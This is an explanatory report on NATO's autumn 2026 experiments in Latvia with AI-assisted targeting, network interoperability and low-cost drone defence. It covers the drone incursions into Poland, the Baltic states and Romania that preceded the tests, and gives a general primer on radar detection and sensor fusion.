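# NATO's tests of AI targeting and low-cost drone defence in Latvia

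## What did NATO test in Latvia, and who ran the tests?

NATO FUSE (Federated Unified Sensing and Effects) was a military technology event that NATO held in Latvia from 28 to 30 October 2026. It concluded about two weeks of field experiments in which soldiers, engineers and companies worked on connecting military systems that different countries had bought separately, using artificial intelligence to turn information into targeting decisions faster, and stopping cheap drones at an affordable cost. Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops and tests future capabilities, led the work. Latvia borders both Russia and Belarus, and the experiments followed a series of drone incursions along NATO's eastern flank, the line of members from Finland to the Black Sea.

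### Dates and places

The series began in the week of 20 October, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's press notice *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026), which describes it as NATO's most ambitious experiment with new technology so far. The ministry expected it to end in late October with NATO FUSE. *Destroying 9 million drones a year*, Cazalet's (2026) eyewitness report for the defence magazine *Warsight*, dates FUSE to 28 to 30 October. NATO (2026), on the event's registration page, invited senior visitors for 29 and 30 October, and the Latvian ministry invited journalists for the 30th. Most of what outsiders know about the two weeks therefore comes from the last few days.

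The FUSE trials do not seem to have continued into November, although much of the press coverage appeared that month. Several events that were not part of FUSE have probably added to the confusion over dates. LMT's *Largest NATO DiBaX to date tests AI-unmanned systems' interoperability* (2025) gives the dates of the previous year's edition as 27 October to 7 November 2025. In 2026 a large troop exercise, Resolute Reforger, overlapped with FUSE in Latvia and lasted until 8 November. Two days later the Lithuanian army opened its own trials of counter-drone equipment with ten companies, as reported in Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian army tests international anti-drone technology at Pabradė range* (2026). Latvia also has a separate drone-testing programme, for which NATO (2026) listed a further campaign starting on 7 December.

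The experiments used two military sites. One is Ādaži, a large base north-east of Riga, which has hosted the yearly communications experiment at the core of the series since 2022. NATO was at first interested in the base because the Latvian armed forces have a mobile network there for testing military uses of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology. *NATO to use Latvia's 5G Test Site* (Wylie, 2023) reported the memorandum that opened the test site to the alliance in August 2023.

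Sēlija, a newer training area in south-east Latvia, joined in 2026. It had already become one of five pilot "innovation ranges" where NATO wants companies to try out uncrewed systems, and NATO (2026) dates its first campaign to 9–13 March. Interceptor drones, which destroy or disable other drones in flight, have room to fly fast and high there. Companies can also test electronic warfare in the open air, according to the copy of NATO's release in ASDNews' *New NATO Innovation Range starts counterdrone technology testing Latvia* (2026). Electronic warfare here mostly means jamming or faking the radio signals that a drone depends on. Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Centre, a defence ministry body that also buys drones for the state, hosts the range, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*.

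### Organisers and participants

ACT led the series in cooperation with the Latvian Ministry of Defence, the Latvian National Armed Forces and LMT Defence, the military business of the Latvian mobile operator LMT. The ministry's *NATO's DiBaX to return to Latvia for 5th anniversary* (2026) describes the firm as co-host and "technology integrator", which means that it provides the infrastructure and technical help other suppliers need to connect their products to a common network. The same announcement presents LMT Defence as a contributor to Latvia's own layered counter-drone defences, so the firm has a commercial interest in the field under test. This is common in defence research, where firms with the relevant skills generally also have products to sell, but it is a reason to want results from other sources as well.

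Nearly 100 defence companies from more than 20 countries took part, alongside representatives of allied armed forces. Just over 30 partners had attended a planning session in Riga in May. In June the ministry promised twice as many partners as in 2025, and by October it reported almost three times as many as before. The ministry did not define "partner", so these multiples show little more than that the event grew a lot.

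NATO also set up a working-level programme at the tests for procurement authorities, companies and investors, and a second programme for chiefs of defence and for national armament directors, who head their countries' weapons purchasing. The second programme's stated aim was to give these officials the operational evidence they would need for decisions on adoption.

### The three strands

Each strand has its own history that began before FUSE. Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale of the US Marine Corps, who leads capability development at ACT, told reporters that the strands together form a single operational chain "to sense, connect, understand, decide, and act."

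Digital Backbone eXperimentation, or DiBaX, is the oldest of the three and concerns communications. The "digital backbone" is NATO's term for the networks, data services and interfaces that let units' equipment exchange information. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) traces DiBaX to 2022 on its programme page; the 2023 edition was still called a "communication networks technology event" and dealt with 5G and low-orbit satellites. Since then the organisers have added uncrewed vehicles, counter-drone scenarios and AI for identifying targets. For 2026, ACT asked for networks that are secure, resilient and open to different makers, with little delay between sending and receiving data. The exhibits included a hydrogen-powered airship from the company Kelluu, which Cazalet saw over a range at Ādaži, monitoring the ground and relaying data for friendly forces. DiBaX also hosted the other two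 strands, which helps explain why some official statements use its name for the whole series.

Next Generation Targeting (NGT) is meant to shorten the time between getting information and acting on it. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) calls this delay "information-to-decision latency" and ranks it as the greatest vulnerability on a battlefield full of drone swarms, missile salvos and jamming. ACT proposes a "federated framework" in which countries keep their own systems and NGT joins them through interchangeable AI components and shared data management. Annibale said commanders should get options that are "timely, trusted, and traceable". Traceability matters because an officer who cannot trace a recommendation back to its evidence has little basis for refusing it. According to ACT's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026), the command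 chose NGT in autumn 2025 as one of its Beacon Projects for 2026, which are efforts it thinks it can move quickly from idea to practical use.

The Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X), another Beacon Project, deals with drones directly. A counter-UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) or counter-drone system is equipment that detects, identifies, tracks or stops drones. "Layered" means that a drone which gets past one kind of defence still has to get past another. *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026), from NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), describes a series of increasingly complex events called Crucible. At the first, in Romania in April 2026, companies tried their equipment against drones that ACT flew in imitation of Russian tactics. The second, in Finland in June, involved linking separate counter-drone cells, which are small self-contained groups of sensors and weapons. The Latvian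 event was called Crucible 4-26. In each three-month cycle, ACT scans the market, tests what it finds and connects what works. It also draws on Ukrainian experience through a joint NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland. Companies joined the Crucible events through an international call for bids and had to show that their products comply with NATO data standards.

### One drone through the chain

To illustrate what the five verbs involve, suppose a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target, flies low across an allied border at night. The best-known drone of this type is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia has used heavily against Ukraine. The organisers in Latvia used a target built to represent it.

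A sensor detects the drone first. It can be any device that detects or observes a target, such as a radar, a camera, a radio receiver or, in this case, a microphone that picks up the sound of the engine. Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO staff officer, also began with the sensor when he described a planned cross-border test to Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*. He first asked what happens to the raw data. A microphone picks up sound, and a person or machine then has to identify that sound as a drone.

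The next step, "connect", is to pass the warning on, and it falls mainly to DiBaX. The drone may be heading for a neighbouring country whose radar and guns come from other manufacturers and use other data formats. The two sets of equipment are interoperable if they can exchange the warning and use it. Otherwise, an officer has to phone it through.

To identify what the microphone has detected, software combines its report with those of other sensors into a track, a continuously updated estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. Position and speed can largely be measured. Identity is harder to establish because a light aircraft or a friendly drone may also be small, slow and noisy, and a mistake passes to everyone who receives the track. The track then appears on the common operating picture, a single display that draws on many sources.

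The decision goes through a command-and-control (C2) system, the software and procedures commanders use to see the situation and direct their forces. The system may rank the drone against other threats and suggest which weapon to use. The commander might approve the suggestion, choose another option, or hold fire until the drone has passed a village. One of the most disputed questions about such systems is how much of this a person must do and how much a machine may do.

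Finally, an effector acts on the target. This can be an interceptor drone, a gun, a missile or a jammer. Sensors are still needed after a hit, because the defenders need to know where the drone comes down. Cazalet photographed the image from a thermal camera as it followed the stand-in Shahed, which was losing height in a long glide after an interception.

The single chain is a useful picture, but I would be cautious about how neatly NGT fits it.

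The Latvian ministry describes the NGT trials as tests for developing deep strike, which means attacks on targets far behind an enemy's front line. If so, the targets would often be launch sites or depots on the ground, and LCI-X would deal with drones in the air. The five verbs still apply, but a wrong identification has different consequences because a ground target may have civilians in it or beside it.

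### Experiment, exercise, demonstration, deployment

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who heads ACT, argued that technology of all kinds now moves too fast for NATO to wait for finished products and then try to join them up, according to Cazalet. He wanted companies to work together with NATO early on, in targeting, networks and counter-drone defence, to discover which problems still need solving and which start-ups should be founded. He told reporters that FUSE was "not an armament show", and said venture capitalists were there so that young companies would not have to look for them afterwards.

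An experiment in this sense succeeds if it teaches the organisers something, and a failed connection between two systems can teach them a lot. An exercise, by contrast, is meant to train people and units. Daily Baltic's *NATO brigade to deploy 3,000 troops in eastern Latvia exercise* (2026) describes one such exercise, Resolute Reforger, in which about 3,000 soldiers and 1,000 pieces of equipment move by road and rail to practise deployment, supply and communications over long distances.

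The two are not always easy to tell apart. In August the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs much of the alliance's information technology, organised Baltic Trust 26 in Latvia with the Latvian armed forces. NCIA (2026) calls it an exercise, but its aims included testing whether systems work together as well as training their operators, and it built on an earlier round of live technical tests. Shephard's article *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* also calls FUSE an exercise throughout, with some reason, since the programme included a scenario with a drone swarm and the evacuation of a casualty by ground robot. Such a scenario shows visitors how the systems are supposed to work together, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so under conditions nobody had prepared for.

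On 27 August, also at Ādaži, the Spanish company GDELS-Santa Bárbara Sistemas was due to hold a sales demonstration of counter-drone systems mounted on an infantry fighting vehicle that Latvia had already ordered. The Latvian Ministry of Defence said in *Ādažu poligonā notiks pretdronu aizsardzības sistēmu C-UAS demonstrācija* that the event would help the armed forces choose suitable equipment for the vehicle. That event involved one supplier and one customer, whereas FUSE involved many of each and required the suppliers to make their products work together, which is harder to rehearse. Still, FUSE's guests included armament directors and investors, so the companies had a strong incentive to look good, whatever Vandier's intentions.

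FUSE did not result in deployment, which means that troops have the equipment, know how to use it and rely on it daily. In early December a general from NATO's land command gave 2027 as the goal for an initial counter-drone capability on the eastern flank, with Latvia among the first eight countries. Teige (2026), in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*, found no deployment date for any individual site in Latvia.

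## Which drone incursions led to the tests, and what did they expose?

The drone incursions help explain why stopping drones became such a large part of the Latvian test programme, but no single incursion led to the tests. Their communications work began in 2022, before nearly all the cases described here. By the time FUSE opened in October 2026, drones from the war in Ukraine had come down in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland and Romania.

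News reports often conflate different kinds of incident. Some of the drones were demonstrably Russian, and some remain unidentified. Others were Ukrainian and had gone astray, probably because Russian jamming had cut them off from satellite navigation. The direction a drone came from doesn't reliably show who owned it, because a Ukrainian drone on its way to a Russian port can enter Latvia from Russia. Russian ownership doesn't prove intent either, since Russian drones can also go astray.

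### Rēzekne, September 2024

In September 2024 a Russian Shahed drone carrying explosives came down near Rēzekne, a city in eastern Latvia close to the Russian border. Latvian officials said at the time that it was meant for Ukraine. The incident raised many questions about how well Latvia could defend itself against drones, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Trains for Drone Warfare in Latvia* (2025). The article covers the first Baltic Trust exercise, held a year after the incident at Sēlija, where NATO would test interceptor drones in 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Janeks Drinks of the Latvian armed forces told the reporters that a driving goal for the hosts was to get better at using drones and defending against them.

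### Poland, 9–10 September 2025

The largest incursion began at about 23:30 on 9 September 2025, when drones started crossing through Belarus into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. The Belarusian military warned Poland and Lithuania that drones were flying out of control over its territory because of jamming, and said it had intercepted several.

Poland sent up F-16 fighters, joined by Dutch F-35s, an Italian early-warning radar aircraft and a Belgian refuelling tanker. German crews in Poland put their Patriot air-defence batteries on high alert and tracked the drones. The authorities closed the airspace over four airports, including Warsaw's main one. The last interception came at 06:45, more than seven hours after the first crossing. The allies shot down up to four drones, most of them with Dutch F-35s. Until then, no NATO country had shot down Russian aircraft over its own territory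 since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022.

It took months to establish how many drones had entered Poland. Poland first reported 19, and a presidential adviser then said 21. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 30, which had fallen in 27 places. A farmer found one in a marsh on 20 September, and another was found in a lignite mine in March 2026. On the prosecutors' count, the fighters stopped about one drone in eight at best. The low first figure suggests that the defenders did not see every drone or could not tell them apart.

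None of the recovered drones carried explosives. Prosecutors called them decoys, which an attacker sends with armed drones to make defenders waste time and ammunition. At least some were Gerberas, a simple Russian type, and they were made of plywood or polystyrene.

The best-known damage of the night came from a missile that a Polish F-16 fired at one of the drones. The missile, an AIM-120 AMRAAM guided missile designed to destroy combat aircraft, went astray and hit a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. It destroyed the roof but did not explode, and nobody was killed or injured. The UN Security Council heard on 12 September that Poland had reported damage from the drones in two villages, including Wyryki. After it emerged that the missile had hit the house, critics accused Prime Minister Donald Tusk of a cover-up, and the president had allegedly not known where the missile came from.

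Whether Russia meant the drones to enter Poland is still in dispute. Poland told the Security Council that it knew the incursion was not a mistake. The British analysts Justin Bronk and Justin Crump judged that its scale made it almost certainly deliberate. Some of the drones contained Polish SIM cards, apparently to let an operator control them over the Polish mobile network. Russia's representative replied that the drones used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 km and could not have reached Poland, and that the Poles had found no warheads.

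The argument from range is weak, since the wrecks were found in Poland. Belarus's explanation, that jamming sent the drones off course, deserves more attention. Jamming can do this, as it did in the Baltic states in 2026, and an early warning from Russia's closest ally fits an accident at least as well as an attack. But jamming would have had to send more than 30 drones the same way in a single night. The incursion was therefore more likely deliberate, though this is inferred from its scale and not from any known order.

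Jānis Sārts, director of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, said that a major information campaign began four hours after the drones arrived and tried to blame Ukraine for them, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). Slow identification can therefore do political as well as military harm, because others can spread their own account of whose drone it was until officials can show the answer.

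### What Eastern Sentry changed

Poland invoked Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which lets a member that feels threatened call the allies together to consult. On 12 September, two days after the incursion, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation with no stated end date that covers the eastern flank by air, sea and land. One of its main purposes is to intercept Russian drones that enter allied airspace. Individual members were previously responsible for this, and Eastern Sentry brought it under a collective policy.

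The Romanian interceptions of July 2026 are examples of this collective defence. Italian and Romanian fighters responded to the same drone, and Romanian jets flew under NATO's operational command when they shot down another. However, Eastern Sentry was not responsible for every allied interception. Jets from Baltic Air Policing, a much older mission in which allies take turns supplying fighters for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, carried out several of the 2026 shoot-downs. Having more fighters on call also did not solve the problem of chasing slow, cheap drones with fast, expensive aircraft.

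### Stray drones in the Baltic states, spring 2026

In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its long-range attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Drones bound for the ports pass close to the Baltic states and Finland, and some strayed off course. One crashed in southern Lithuania on 23 March. On 25 March another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, about 2 km from the Russian border, without hurting anyone or interrupting the power supply. A third came down the same day in the Latvian municipality of Krāslava. On 29 March two drones fell near Kouvola in Finland. One was a Ukrainian AN-196 with an unexploded warhead, which the Finnish authorities destroyed. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic interference.

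The incidents then became more frequent. Those of May 2026 varied a good deal in how well the defenders followed what was happening:

| Date and place | Drones and likely origin | Detection and response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May, Rēzekne, Latvia | Two, probably Ukrainian | Late phone alerts; French fighters scrambled | Explosion at an oil depot; damage to four empty tanks |
| 17 May, Utena district, Lithuania | One, probably Ukrainian | Military radar missed it; residents reported it | Crash in a field |
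| 19 May, southern Estonia | One, probably Ukrainian | Radar tracked it; a Romanian F-16 shot it down | Wreck in a field |
| 20 May, Vilnius area, Lithuania | One, owner unknown | Radar lost it after it came in from Latvia | Halt to flights and trains; members of parliament in a shelter |
| 21 May, Latvia | At least one, from Belarus, owner unknown | Sensors recorded neither its exit nor a crash | Fate unknown |
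| 23 May, Lake Drīdzis, Latvia | One, owner unknown | Sensors missed it, so no alert went out | Explosion on the water; no injuries |

The Rēzekne case had the greatest consequences, although the two stray drones hurt nobody. Residents near the border received alerts between 4:09 and 8:51 a.m., and several municipalities closed their schools. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa criticised delays in the warnings to mobile phones. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, took responsibility for the failure to shoot the drones down safely and resigned. The crisis that followed led to Siliņa's resignation and the fall of her government.

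The Baltic governments held Russia responsible, on the grounds that its invasion was the reason any of these drones were in the air. Russian officials suggested instead that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks, which the three foreign ministers denied in a joint statement on 10 April. Latvian officials did not at first rule out that Russia had sent captured Ukrainian drones as a provocation. The Lithuanian military specialist Vaidotas Malinionis believes that Russia jams the drones to provoke such incidents and put pressure on its neighbours. This is possible, but the jamming alone is weak evidence of its motive, because Russia would have good reason to jam drones on their way to its oil ports even if it had no interest in Latvia.

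The incidents continued into the summer. On 8 June, the Latvian military announced that a drone from Russia had been intercepted over the east of the country, according to Euronews' *Drone from Russia shot down in eastern Latvia, military says* (2026). In August, NATO jets shot down another drone near Balvi, in the north-east. The Latvian forces blamed Russian electronic warfare for its entry, according to Карп’як in *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією*, a report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service. It was less clear who had launched the drone, and AFP's *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* described an investigation into its origin. The military expected more such incidents for as long as the war lasts, according to Euronews' *NATO Baltic Air Policing jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (2026).

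### Romania opens fire, July 2026

Romania recorded the most drone incursions in 2026. Its defence ministry counted 30 between 1 January and 27 September, against nine in all of 2025, according to *More resolve than resources* (2026), an analysis by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. That was more than 60 per cent of all incursions into Romania since 2022. Most of the drones were Russian and a few were Ukrainian. Romania lies just across the Danube from Ukrainian ports, and drones crossed the border during attacks on Ukraine.

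In May a Russian drone from one such attack struck an apartment block in the Danube town of Galați and injured a mother and her child. Until then Romania had mostly responded by scrambling jets, collecting debris, building shelters near the border and protesting to Moscow. Despite strong opposition from nationalist parties, parliament had passed a law in 2025 that allowed the armed forces to shoot drones down, but they had not used it. The Romanian analyst Radu Tudor, in ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026), called the Galați strike "a kind of psychological trigger". He thought NATO members had probably agreed on the earlier restraint because they feared escalation.

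The first shoot-down came on 24 July. Surveillance systems picked up an object at 9:39, and two Italian Eurofighters and two Romanian F-16s responded. An F-16 pilot destroyed the drone at around 11:00 over Padina, 114 km from Bucharest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Romania shoots down drone in its airspace for first time*. President Nicușor Dan stressed that the pilot could fire from above because the area was uninhabited. Part of the roughly 80 minutes between detection and shoot-down may have been spent finding a safe place to shoot.

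Romanian pilots shot down two more drones in the next two days. ABC News' *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone* (2026) reported that the last fell over the Black Sea after two F-16s took off from Fetești under NATO's operational command. Foreign Minister Oana Țoiu said that fragments proved the drones' Russian origin "beyond any doubt". Romania presented the Russian ambassador with a piece of one and expelled a Russian diplomat. The Russian embassy replied that Russia had never directed combat drones at Romanian territory. The two statements are partly compatible because the fragments show who built the drones, while the embassy's denial concerns where Russia meant them to go.

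NATO ambassadors met on 12 August to discuss the violations in Romania and Poland and held Russia fully responsible (Dumitrescu, 2026, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*). By October, Spanish F-18s were also shooting down Russian drones over Romania, and the alarm was going off every two days, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*.

### After the tests, November 2026

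Several serious incursions happened too late to have influenced FUSE, but they show that the problem was far from solved when the companies left.

On the night of 10–11 November three drones entered Latvia. Two crossed the eastern border for a minute or two. The third came in from Lithuania at about 2:30 and flew the length of the country from south to north. Latvian forces raised and lifted alerts district by district as it moved, according to their timeline in InternetUA's *Латвія заявила про заліт трьох дронів у свій повітряний простір* (2026). NATO fighters had taken off while the drone was still over Lithuania, and Latvian air-defence and interceptor-drone units were ready, but it left Latvian airspace under its own power.

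Three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles landed in Poland on 20 November. Three days later, a Russian surveillance drone briefly crossed the border during another attack on Ukraine. This time, military radar followed the drone throughout its flight, and commanders gave permission to shoot, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026). They held fire after it turned back east. A deputy defence minister explained in Reuters' *Poland blames Russia for drone incursion as fears grow of Ukraine conflict* (2026) that it had been flying over a densely populated area, where debris could have caused serious damage. Another deputy minister, Paweł Zalewski, called the crossing intentional because it was "hard to imagine this being a coincidence". NATO agreed to send an AWACS early-warning aircraft to Poland in response to the missiles.

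Four days after that, an unidentified drone briefly entered eastern Latvia while Russia's Leningrad region was fighting off a drone attack. The timing suggests it was a stray Ukrainian drone, but nobody had confirmed this. Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) reports that Latvia took the new step of sending up an interceptor drone alongside the NATO jets.

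### The weaknesses

The most basic weakness is poor radar coverage close to the ground. Radar signals travel in roughly straight lines, so hills, trees and the curve of the Earth hide low-flying objects from ground radar, and a small plastic-foam drone reflects little of the signal anyway. The drones in the Utena district and at Lake Drīdzis got through undetected. The Polish radar track of November shows that coverage is not bad everywhere, and some apparent failures may not be failures. In September 2026 a Russian military drone washed up on a Polish beach, although the armed forces had detected no airspace violation since 31 July, according to Meduza's *Polish authorities say they found a Russian drone on the country’s territory* (2026). The drone may have fallen into the Baltic outside Polish airspace and drifted in.

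The gaps are worse at borders. On 19 May, when the Romanian pilot shot down the drone over Estonia, a drone had also set off an alert in Latvia, and it remained unclear whether it was the same one. The next day a drone flew from Latvia into Lithuania and disappeared from radar. If two neighbours cannot tell whether they are seeing the same drone, they cannot know how many are still in the air. A shared track would solve this, and producing one is a large part of what ACT wanted the companies in Latvia to do.

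Warning and identification were also slow. In the Rēzekne case, the prime minister doubted that the alert system had worked as it should. But quick, wide alerts are disruptive. The one in Vilnius stopped flights and trains and sent members of parliament underground because of a single drone that did no known damage. More precise tracking would allow the authorities to warn fewer people for less time. Officials have often had to wait for the wreckage, as in Romania, before they could say whose drone it was, which is too late to help whoever must decide whether to fire.

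Unclear authority to fire was only part of the difficulty, and only in some places. Romania had its law for months before a pilot used it, so the obstacle there was at least as much political as legal. Poland had given permission in November 2026 and still did not shoot. Its commanders weighed the harm a surveillance drone might do against the danger of its debris to people below, which they had reason to take seriously after Wyryki-Wola. Clearer rules would not remove that choice, but an interceptor that hits reliably with a small charge or none might make it easier, as might a track good enough to show that the drone will soon be over empty fields.

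The final weakness is cost. In September 2025 the allies used F-35s, a tanker and air-to-air missiles against drones made partly of polystyrene, and in July 2026 four fighters responded to one drone over Romania. Poland nominally had a cheaper anti-drone system, SkyCTRL, but the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that the defence ministry had put off modernising it for 18 months for lack of money and that it was effectively out of action. Poland and Romania have since acquired MEROPS, which launches relatively cheap drones about a metre long to bring down Shaheds and similar drones. Whether these interceptors are cheap enough and hit often enough is a separate question.

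### Is the threat exaggerated?

There is a reasonable case that the threat has been overstated. The incidents described so far injured two people, both in Galați. The only deaths on NATO territory that stand out came in November 2022, when a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile killed two Poles at Przewodów. Ukraine, by comparison, counted 96 Russian drones on the night of 23–24 November 2026 alone. Many of the drones in the Baltic states were not Russian, and those in Poland in 2025 carried no explosives. The response has damaged a house, closed airports and frightened people far from any drone. Wojtek, a pensioner from south-eastern Poland, told Reuters that missiles and drones "end up going astray" and that Poland was scrambling jets for nothing. But he also wanted the missiles and drones shot down before they reached the border.

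Officials have also drawn strong conclusions from small events. On 23 September 2026 a Russian military helicopter flew about 300 metres into Polish airspace and stayed for 42 seconds. The Polish command concluded that Russia was "once again testing the readiness of our air defense", according to Meduza's *Poland says Russian military helicopter violated its airspace* (2026). That may be right, but a navigational error would look much the same. Nine days earlier the same command had been more careful, saying it could not link the drone on the beach to any Russian attack.

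Low casualties so far owe a good deal to luck. The oil tanks at Rēzekne happened to be empty. The drone at Kouvola came down with a live warhead, and the one in Galați hit a building where people were living. A warhead that arrives by accident is as dangerous to the people below as one sent deliberately. Incursions into Romania more than tripled in a year. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, called drones crashing on NATO territory a real threat rather than a theoretical one.

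This addresses doubts about whether defences are needed better than doubts about Russian intentions. A government can want better radar and cheaper interceptors without believing that every drone is a deliberate probe. Whether the drones are strays also affects what it should buy. If most are, they will tend to come singly or in small groups, and the defenders mainly need to see them early and bring them down safely. A deliberate attack could involve armed drones in far greater numbers, and fighters would soon run short of missiles even if they never missed.

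## How are sensors and command systems connected so that a drone can be tracked?

For two neighbours such as Latvia and Estonia to tell whether they are seeing the same drone, sensors on both sides of the border have to detect it, software has to match their reports, and a network has to carry the result between systems that were not designed to work together. The physics of detection has long been well understood. Matching reports and connecting systems are harder, and DiBaX focused mostly on connecting systems.

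### Why small drones are hard to find

A ground radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. Over flat ground, the curve of the Earth limits its range in kilometres to about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the target, both in metres. With the antenna on a 10 m mast, an airliner at 10,000 m comes over the radar's horizon at about 425 km. A drone at 100 m does so at about 54 km. A Shahed-type drone flies about 50 metres a second and would take 18 minutes to cover that distance. That would be a useful amount of warning, but hills and woods reduce it, and so does every minute that people spend working out what the object is.

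A drone's small size reduces the range at which radar can detect it, but by less than one might expect. Engineers express how strongly an object reflects radar as an area, called its radar cross-section. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. A radar that can detect an aircraft with a cross-section of 1 m² at 100 km can therefore detect a drone with a cross-section of 0.01 m², a hundredth as large, at about 32 km.

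Low speed also makes a drone hard to detect. The ground usually returns a much stronger echo than a drone does, so radars separate aircraft from the ground by the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that a moving object causes. Traditional air-defence radars filter out slow objects because nearly all of them are irrelevant. If operators relax the filter to catch a small drone at 60 km/h, the screen fills with birds and cars. A Shahed is fast enough to stand out from most birds, but not from light aircraft.

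### What each kind of sensor can contribute

Drone defences use four main kinds of sensor. The table gives their ranges to an order of magnitude, because they vary with the size of the drone, the terrain, the weather and the price of the equipment.

| Sensor | What it measures | Typical range | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and direction from the echo, and speed towards or away from the radar | A few km for a small quadcopter, tens of km for a Shahed-sized drone | Birds, road traffic, wind turbines |
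| Passive radio receiver | Direction and type of the signals that a drone transmits | A few km to a few tens of km | Wi-Fi, mobile phones and other ordinary transmitters |
| Microphones | Direction and pitch of engine or propeller noise | A few hundred metres for an electric drone, a few km for a petrol engine | Motorcycles, chainsaws, light aircraft, wind |
| Optical or thermal camera | Direction and shape, in visible light or heat | About 1 to 10 km in clear weather | Birds, distant aircraft, warm objects in the background |

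Of the four, only radar normally measures distance by itself. A single camera or group of microphones gives only a direction, so software needs a second one in another place to locate the drone where the two directions cross. Sound also takes about nine seconds to travel 3 km, and a Shahed flies another 440 metres in that time.

Passive receivers emit nothing and can often identify a drone's model from its radio link. But a drone on a pre-programmed route may not transmit at all. Some of the drones that entered Poland in September 2025 carried SIM cards. A drone connected to the mobile network does transmit, but its signal is mixed in with those of thousands of phones.

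Cameras give people the best evidence of what an object is, but they have a narrow field of view when zoomed in, so another sensor has to show them where to point. Fog or low cloud can also make them useless. It is therefore sensible to use radar and microphones to find the object and a camera to confirm what it is. Enough cheap microphones can fill the gaps that hills leave in radar coverage. The Latvian Ministry of Defence particularly emphasised sensors, and connecting them to effectors, in the 2026 programme.

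### From a detection to a shared track

Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors. It starts with a detection, which is a single report that a sensor has picked something up. For others to use it, a detection must include a time, a position or direction, an estimate of its error, and an identifier for the sensor it came from.

The software first puts all detections on the same clock and the same map. If two clocks differ by just two seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second appears in two places 100 metres apart. If a crew sets up its radar just one degree out of line, an object 20 km away appears about 350 metres to one side.

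The software next matches new detections to known objects, a step engineers call association. It predicts where each object should be by now and checks whether a detection is close enough to that prediction, given the errors in both. Two drones flying close together may appear as one on the screen, and one drone may appear as two if a radar tracking it is badly aligned. A looser limit on the distance makes merging more likely and a tighter limit makes splitting more likely, so no setting avoids both errors. Swarms make the limit harder to choose because several objects fall within it at once.

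A single detection that doesn't match an existing track might be a bird or electrical noise, so software usually waits for several detections in a plausible sequence before it starts a new track. It deletes the track after enough missed detections. Between detections, it moves the estimated position forward along the object's course and gradually widens the margin of error. It corrects the estimate with each new detection.

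Suppose, for example, that a radar places a drone 12,000 metres east of a reference point, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 100 metres. At the same moment, a group of microphones places it at 12,300 metres, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The 300-metre difference could easily come from measurement error, since the standard deviation of the difference is √(100² + 200²), or about 224 metres. The software can therefore reasonably treat the two estimates as reports of one drone.

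A simple average would be 12,150 metres, but this would give the microphones as much influence as the more precise radar. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

- Radar: 1 / 100² = 0.0001
- Microphones: 1 / 200² = 0.000025

The weights add up to 0.000125, so the radar gets 80 per cent and the microphones 20 per cent. The combined position is 0.8 × 12,000 + 0.2 × 12,300 = 12,060 metres. Its variance is 1 / 0.000125 = 8,000, so the new standard deviation is about 89 metres. Adding the less precise microphones therefore reduces the standard deviation by only about 11 metres compared with the radar alone. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method since the 1960s, repeats this kind of calculation for position and speed together at every update, using the prediction in place of one of the sensors.

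The arithmetic assumes that the two errors are independent, but in a multinational network they can easily be correlated. For example, Latvia might send its radar track to Lithuania, whose system sends it back under a new number. If the Latvian software treats the returned track as data from a second radar, it will combine two copies of the same estimate and reduce the calculated standard deviation from 100 metres to 71, even though it has no new information. The data must therefore include the identifier of the original sensor.

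### Classification and confidence

To identify a tracked object, software compares its speed, sound, shape and radio signals with those of known types. It then labels the object with a type and a confidence value, ideally the probability that the label is right. That probability depends on both the sensors and how common the type is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 slow, low tracks are attack drones. A microphone classifier that flags 80 per cent of the attack drones and 10 per cent of everything else will flag 8 drones and 9 other objects, so a flagged track has a 47 per cent chance of being an attack drone. If a thermal camera then flags 90 per cent of those drones and 10 per cent of those other objects, a track that both sensors flag has an 89 per cent chance. This again assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. A small petrol-engined aircraft that sounds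 like a Shahed may also look like one at night, in which case the true figure is lower.

The same flag would be more credible on a night when hundreds of drones were attacking a nearby port than on a summer afternoon near a flying club. Two countries' systems may therefore assign different confidence values to the same object even if both are working correctly.

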